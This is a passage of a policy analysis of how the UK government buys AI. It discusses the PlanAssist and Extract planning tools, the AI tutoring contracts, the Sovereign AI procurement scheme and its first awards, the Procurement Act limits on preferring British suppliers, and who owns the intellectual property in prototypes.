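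Google DeepMind has since reported in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) that the tool, now called PlanAssist, reduced the time for assessing householder applications by up to 58%. Osley reported that the government described the same figure as a cut in the time officers spend on key tasks.

MHCLG aimed instead to halve the time an average application takes, from eight weeks to four, according to the government's press release *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. An application spends much of that time waiting. If an officer works on one for five hours, cutting that by 58% saves about three hours, but the public consultation still lasts 21 days and the file may still sit in a queue. The saving could let councils clear their queues faster, but confirming this would require figures for the whole process.

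Officers' time is also a poor measure of whether the tool's advice is right. Mike Kiely, who chairs the Planning Officers Society, told a London Assembly committee that a system he had seen while advising a bidder for the contract seemed to look for a reason to recommend refusing each application. Osley noted that Kiely did not suggest this was PlanAssist. A prototype can do well in an hour's demonstration and still have a bias like this, which would show up only if someone compared its advice with officers' decisions over many cases.

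The government plans to extend PlanAssist to 15 councils and to offer it to every council in England by the end of 2027. Under the contract, MHCLG can still stop after the pilot.

### Research contracts for AI tutors

DSIT used the research and development exemption for AI tutoring in schools. Its *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* provides for up to eight identical contracts, under which suppliers help design a quality standard for AI tutors and start developing tools that meet it. DSIT ran a three-stage competition, although the law did not require one, and modelled it on the competitive flexible procedure. It published a tender notice on 6 May 2026 and the first version of the award notice on 16 June.

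Under the terms, each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype, and DSIT and i.AI own the standard. They will share it, along with information from the schools, in an online "reading room" open to other companies. A firm outside the programme can therefore learn what the government wants without repeating the research, which makes a later competition fairer.

The contracts do not cover supplying tutoring tools to schools, so DSIT or its successors will have to buy those separately. The government has said the tools could support up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. So far it has paid only for research, which has not yet had any effect on pupils' results.

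The three purchases compare as follows:

| | GOV.UK assistant | Planning tool | AI tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Open competition below the threshold | Competitive flexible procedure | Competition outside the Act |
| Time from tender notice to award | About five months | 101 days | About six weeks |
| Suppliers | Anthropic | Google Cloud, with Google DeepMind and Faculty | Up to eight |
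| Unpaid work | The whole 12-month pilot | A two-week prototype | None stated |
| Way to scale | A later procurement | Options in the same contract | A later procurement |

The planning contract is the easiest to scale, because MHCLG advertised the later stages at the start. The drawback is that a single winner gets all the later work. The tutoring programme keeps up to eight suppliers in contention, but schools will have to wait for another tender.

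### From pilots to wider use

The software with the widest rollout to councils is Extract, which turns old planning documents, some of them handwritten, into data. i.AI and MHCLG built it within government and tried it in 20 planning authorities. The government had promised it to all English councils by spring 2026, and i.AI opened it to them on 4 June. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) confirmed that access is free.

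It is less clear how much time Extract will save. MHCLG's *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (2026), a round-up of press reports, mentions 250,000 hours a year nationally and about 255 hours for the average council. Across England's 317 planning authorities, 255 hours each comes to about 81,000 hours, about a third of the national figure. The two estimates may cover different periods or tasks. Both are forecasts that depend on how many councils use the tool.

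Minute, the meeting summariser, had reached 1,000 officials in 22 councils by January 2026, according to the UK government. At an average of about 45 officials per council, it was still closer to a large pilot than a national service. MHCLG was turning it into a live service for all councils.

By May 2026 DSIT had closed four other tools before they got that far: Caddy, which it had once picked out for scaling; Redbox, which summarised policy papers for civil servants; Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; and Medguard, a support tool for pharmacists. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, said newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them, Global Government Forum reported. That is a good reason to close a tool, and a method built on cheap pilots should produce plenty of closures. It also suggests that building general office tools in government was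 a poor bet, because the big software companies were about to sell similar ones. Extract does a narrower job that few companies had much reason to take on.

The largest numbers come from the NHS, where the AI Diagnostic Fund has helped to bring AI to 2.4 million chest X-rays, a third of the NHS total, according to the UK government. The fund was already under way when Clifford cited it in his plan. Its rollout met delays, which researchers led by University College London have studied. The X-ray count shows that hospitals are using the software, but judging whether patients benefit would also require data on how often it finds cancers that doctors would have missed, how often it raises false alarms, and whether results arrive sooner.

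### The claim that 38 of 50 actions are complete

In January 2026 the UK government published a progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*. Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, wrote in its foreword that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". The introduction makes a narrower claim, that the government had "met our commitments against" 38 of them. The government also launched an online dashboard that tracks each action.

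Under the narrower wording, DSIT could meet its promises to "scope" Clifford's main proposals without changing how any public body buys AI.

The progress report's evidence on public-sector AI covers items at very different stages. The Accelerator Tenders, i.AI's scan function and a commercial strategy are new ways of working inside government. The report has no figures for how many companies had used the scan function or won work through it. At the time, the planning tool had gone to tender but had no winner, Extract was still in development, and the tutoring trials had only been announced. The report gives usage figures only for Minute and the chest X-ray software, and neither figure measures whether a service had improved.

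The headline numbers the UK government published alongside the report have a similar weakness. One is that Extract takes two minutes to pull the key information out of a planning document. This measures the software's speed, and most councils could not yet use it at the time. For the procurement recommendations, then, "met" is best understood to mean that government had set something up. A few services, notably GOV.UK Chat and Extract, have reached the public or councils since the government made its claim.

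### Who is responsible now

The July 2026 break-up of DSIT split these projects among several departments. The UK government says a new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser, sets the overall direction. i.AI's work now appears to come under the Cabinet Office, because that department and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the Liverpool project.

The GOV.UK assistant presumably moved with GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. MHCLG holds the planning contract. The tutoring programme came from DSIT and i.AI, but it relies on the Department for Education, which hosts the reading room. The kind of scaling service Clifford wanted would have to work across all four departments.

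One argument for the change is that the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister. The Institute for Government, a think tank, acknowledged that DSIT had at first struggled to influence other departments, but warned that moving responsibilities again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus, just as DSIT had recovered from its previous reorganisation. Some of the digital teams had joined DSIT only in July 2024. Laura Gilbert, a former director of i.AI, asked in Computer Weekly whether ministers had simply repeated what "the last two governments did to the exact same people".

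## Buying from British AI firms

Anthropic won the work on the GOV.UK assistant and Google won the planning tool, so American companies lead the two most prominent AI projects since the plan. Clifford's advice on procurement allows for this. In recommendation 43, he wanted the state to be a "market shaper" that engaged suppliers "from the UK and around the world". Contracts would set standards for quality and performance that suppliers from any country could meet.

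In Recommendation 50, Clifford proposed a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to help create "national champions", British companies at the frontier of AI. He thought private investors would not back a British challenger on their own for at least two or three years, because the leading firms were too far ahead. His models were Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s, which steered investment into chosen industries. The unit would offer companies investment, computing power, data and public contracts. In exchange, the UK would get a share of the economic gains and some influence over the governance of frontier AI.

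A department following recommendation 43 would buy the best product at a good price, while one following recommendation 50 might pay more, or take a bigger risk, because the supplier is British. The government's AI Commercial Strategy of January 2026 is closer to the first approach. Its preference for buying from the market suits companies that already have a finished product, so its other preference, for running challenges, is more likely to help a British startup.

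### Lower barriers, early purchases and British preference

Help for small firms, early purchases of unproven products and preference for British suppliers have quite different costs and legal positions, though ministers tend to present them as one policy.

Removing barriers means dropping rules that keep out firms able to do the work, wherever they come from. *Public procurement in the national interest* (2026), a policy paper by the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, gives an example. Officials excluded a startup from G-Cloud 15, a newer edition of the government's online catalogue, because it had raised money through an agreement that gives investors shares later. They had mistaken this for debt, an error that costs taxpayers almost nothing to correct, and had excluded more than fifty other suppliers for the same reason.

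Buying early means paying for a product before anyone knows how well it works. The startup gets income without selling shares, and a customer it can show to investors. Founders and investors told the CMA that one major early customer could transform a firm's chances of raising money, especially in the UK, where they thought investors were more cautious than in the US. They would benefit from such a policy, but their reasoning is plausible. The CMA also cautioned that getting more small firms into public contracts is not the same as helping the few that could become large.

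Preferring British suppliers means turning away a foreign company that might be better or cheaper. There can be good reasons to do this, such as keeping control of something the armed forces depend on, or giving a new industry time to grow. The CMA warned that the loss can exceed any difference in price, because foreign competition also pushes domestic firms to improve. It recommended keeping several British firms in competition, setting a date to review the support, and being precise about what buying British is supposed to achieve.

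A company's owners, engineers, patents and profits can all be in different countries. Clifford's plan lists DeepMind among Britain's "local AI winners", though Google has owned it for years. DeepMind is a good example if the aim is skilled jobs in London, but a poor one if the aim is control over the technology in a dispute with the US.

In 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The CMA called the suspension "a particularly acute example" of the risk of depending on overseas suppliers. The US has since lifted the ban, according to Pinsent Masons. But Anthropic is building the GOV.UK assistant. A similar order covering the model behind it could leave jobseekers without the service until GDS found a replacement.

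### What the law allows

The Procurement Act 2023 lets departments lower barriers for small firms and buy prototypes, but it gives them much less freedom to prefer British bidders. If a trade agreement listed in the Act protects a foreign supplier, a buyer may not treat it worse than a British one in an ordinary tender above the thresholds. The widest of these agreements is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members include the US, the EU and Japan. British companies get similar access to public contracts abroad, which they could lose if the UK stopped honouring its commitments.

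The government has more freedom with small contracts and research. Central departments may reserve contracts below the thresholds for UK suppliers, and the exemption for research and development services covers contracts of any value. The state can therefore favour British firms most easily at the pilot stage, but it usually has to open the large contract for the finished product to American and European competitors. A British startup could show that its product works in a publicly funded pilot and then lose the national contract to a company such as Microsoft.

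National security is the main exception. In guidance issued in 2026, the government recognised that buyers may need more flexibility over strategically important capabilities, as the CMA noted. Ministers have not made this a general rule for computing services. The UK has not required public bodies to use a "sovereign cloud", one operated, located and governed entirely within one country, according to Pinsent Masons.

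A British-only rule for cloud services would also leave the government with few suppliers to choose from. Microsoft and Amazon each have 30% to 40% of the UK market for cloud infrastructure, and no British company operates on their scale. The government accounts for only about 5% of demand, which limits its influence on the market. The CMA nevertheless thinks that carefully designed contracts, such as ones that make switching supplier easier, could create opportunities for smaller providers.

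The government also changed its Social Value Model in 2026. This policy, which gives bidders marks for wider benefits to society, now concentrates on jobs and skills. Buyers no longer have to give social value a minimum weight in contracts below £1 million, so small firms should have fewer forms to fill in. For contracts above £5 million, the minimum weight rose from 10% to 20%. If a British bidder scores 90 out of 100 for jobs and skills and a foreign one scores 50, the British bidder's lead at the minimum weight is now eight marks in the final total instead of four, enough to decide a close contest.

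Foreign companies can also earn these marks by hiring and training people in the UK, and they may even score higher than British firms. A small British defence firm told the CBI, a business group, that it had scored very low on social value because few of its suppliers were small British companies. It understood that the winner, an American multinational, had scored higher. The new model drops supply chains from the criteria, which should prevent that result, but a large company can still promise more apprenticeships than a firm of twenty people.

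### The Sovereign AI procurement scheme

Sovereign AI is now a public venture fund with up to £500 million to buy shares in young companies. It has also offered selected startups up to a million hours of processor time on public supercomputers, and it repays visa costs for some of the specialists they recruit, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. In August 2026 it added public contracts to its support for startups.

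The unit had asked companies for their views that spring. Stotles' copy of the notice, *Request for Information*, shows that officials were then considering an £80 million scheme with contracts of up to £5 million each. The chancellor, John Healey, launched the final version on 31 August, worth up to £100 million according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Contracts range from £250,000 to £10 million, though Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) puts most of them at around £1 million to £3 million.

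The scheme opened with four challenges:

- **NHS productivity.** The health department wants systems that automate routine work, coordinate care or help staff make decisions.
- **Computing efficiency.** The business and science department and ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab want hardware or software that makes public AI computing cheaper to run.
- **Defence.** The Ministry of Defence wants AI that works across its systems, including for soldiers in close combat with unreliable connections.
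- **Agent security.** The National Cyber Security Centre wants ways for an organisation's security chief to judge whether a particular AI agent is safe to use for a particular job, or to make it safer.

Applicants must be UK-registered startups or small and medium-sized firms that develop AI in the UK. They join an approved supplier list, then submit a full proposal. Independent technical experts, Sovereign AI and the department behind the challenge assess the proposal, according to *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme* (Salvador, 2026), which draws on the official competition guidance. The technology should be past basic research but may still need testing before full use.

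Bidders do not need a minimum turnover, trading history or cash reserve, so a firm with £300,000 in annual sales can bid for a £1 million contract. It can also ask for money upfront if it would otherwise struggle to pay its staff during the project. These terms are much closer to what Clifford wanted than those of the GOV.UK pilot, where the supplier works unpaid for a year.

The scheme seems designed to fit the research exemption, which would explain how it can exclude foreign companies from contracts well above the thresholds. Salvador reported that at least half of each contract's value must be spent directly on research and development services. Sovereign AI limits the scheme to work done before wider deployment. The eligibility rules concern where a company is registered and does its work, so they would not necessarily exclude a British startup with mostly American shareholders or stop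 an American company from buying a winning company later.

The unit's roles as investor and buyer could also conflict. Sovereign AI may hold shares in a company that bids for one of its contracts, and those shares would probably rise in value if the company won. The outside experts and the department provide some protection, but publishing the unit's shareholdings next to each award would make conflicts easier to spot.

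### The first contracts and the October money

The first two awards came on 2 December 2026, 93 days after the scheme opened. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) named the winners as Arondite, a defence technology company, and Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run. By then the government was describing the scheme as worth £180 million.

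Arondite's £3.1 million contract pays for software that lets the armed forces swap one AI model for another without replacing the underlying systems. Doubleword will receive £2 million over 18 months to give government access to leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on computers in the UK. The company aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. If it does, government would recover the cost of the contract after buying output that would have cost £4 million at the old price. If prices elsewhere also halved in those 18 months, the saving would disappear, though the UK would still be able to run the models itself.

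Both projects would make it easier to cope with another American export ban, but the contracts are too small to fund a British rival to the leading models. Clifford wanted champions at several "layers" of the industry, and Britain may be more likely to produce them in software that connects or runs other companies' models.

The winners are weaker evidence that the scheme brings in newcomers. Arondite already supplied the Royal Navy and an army brigade, and had recently won a multi-million-pound navy contract. Doubleword had tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI, one of the public supercomputers. Both firms might have met a track record requirement anyway. The awards for the NHS and agent security challenges, which the government has yet to announce, may be a better test.

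Arondite's growth also shows why the policy is hard to judge. When the state is a company's main customer, the company's growth may reflect state spending more than the quality of its products. The CMA therefore advised the Ministry of Defence to look at exports and sales outside defence. By that standard, Arondite's sales from its planned Oslo office will be more informative than the size of its British workforce.

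The scheme is small. At £1 million to £3 million each, £180 million would pay for 60 to 180 contracts over several years. That is about 15% of the value of the AI contracts that Piggott counted in 2025 alone. James Wise, Sovereign AI's chief executive, called it "a drop in the ocean of Government spend initially", and said he hoped it would lead to a bigger change in how government buys new technology. A second round opens on 7 December, according to Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*.

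Before his autumn Budget, Healey promised another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. That money is for buying shares in companies, not their products. A separate £60 million for cyber defence includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and security firms, which is nearer to procurement. The Treasury also promised to look into a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where public bodies and industry could test AI agents for cyber defence.

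The government is testing another way to be an early customer, an advance market commitment. It has promised to spend up to £100 million on British startups' AI hardware for public supercomputers, but only on products that reach a set level of performance. The company and its investors take the risk of failure in return for an assured buyer if the product meets that target, whereas under a research contract the state pays for the work even if the prototype fails. This arrangement suits chips, whose speed is fairly easy to measure, better than a tool for coordinating hospital care, where people may disagree about what counts as success.

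### Who owns the prototype

Sanchez-Graells saw a loophole in Clifford's approach on the day the plan came out, well before the scheme existed. A department can award a contract for a prototype without competition, and the Act does not require the supplier to hand over what it makes. In its guidance, the government prefers to leave the intellectual property with the supplier when new code is hard to separate from the supplier's existing product, as with most online software. The department could then argue that only this supplier has the rights to the product and award it the national rollout contract without competition too, so public money would have created a monopoly. He suggested that the Crown should own the intellectual property in AI prototypes by default.

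The scheme avoids the first half of this problem because companies have to compete for the research contracts. The second half remains possible because winners own what they develop, while government gets a licence to use the outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes. Officials explained in the request for information that they wanted these rights to comply with procurement law and retain knowledge, and did not intend to make money from the intellectual property. The licence therefore does not give government the share of the gains that Clifford wanted in return for the unit's support, unless Sovereign AI also owns shares in the company.

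The licence's protection depends on whether a rival could use it to take over the work. In the spring proposal, it covered only what a company creates during the project, not the technology it already had. Arondite's project adds two capabilities to Cobalt, its existing platform. The Ministry of Defence could have full rights to use the new capabilities and still find them of little use without Cobalt. The contract should make it easier to switch AI models, but it may also make the company that connects them harder to replace.

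A supplier's ownership of the rights to its software does not automatically justify a direct award. The buyer must also show that there is no reasonable alternative, and a rival may be able to do the same job with different software. But a department that has spent two years fitting its systems around one product will find it easy to believe that there is no reasonable alternative.

Crown ownership would deal with this, but it would badly hurt the startups the scheme is meant to help. Their code is often the main thing they have to offer investors, and a company that cannot sell its product elsewhere is unlikely to become a national champion. A better compromise would let the company keep ownership but give government the right to have other contractors maintain and adapt the product for public services, including any older code the product needs to run. In its AI tutoring programme, DSIT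 partly addressed the problem in another way, by keeping ownership of the quality standard and sharing it with rival firms.

### When a good pilot leads nowhere

Startups tend to complain of the opposite problem, that a successful pilot does not lead to a contract. The CMA described an AI company that charged a government department under £10,000, less than it thought the work was worth, to trial software that checked documents for accuracy. The trial went well enough for the official in charge to secure £100,000 for a full rollout, but the procurement team insisted on a competition and did not have the staff to run one. Colleagues suggested adding the work to a global consultancy's existing multi-million-pound contract.

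This is the startup's own account, passed on by a lobby group, the Startup Coalition. If it is accurate, the Act was probably not the obstacle. With VAT, £100,000 becomes £120,000, below the £135,018 threshold for central government, so the full tendering rules would not have applied. The department's own rules or habits must have required the competition. In another of the CMA's cases, a department told a company to wait until other suppliers had entered the market, so that it could hold a competitive tender. A firm that had paid for its own trial would still have had to wait and then compete for the contract.

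The CMA wants government to make more use of staged contracts that keep several suppliers in development and include options for later work. MHCLG did some of this with the planning tool by advertising the rollout at the start. Sovereign AI would find that hard to copy. Salvador noted that winning one of its contracts does not guarantee deployment across government. If a contract did include a national rollout, it would probably no longer count as research, and the unit would legally have to let foreign companies bid for it.
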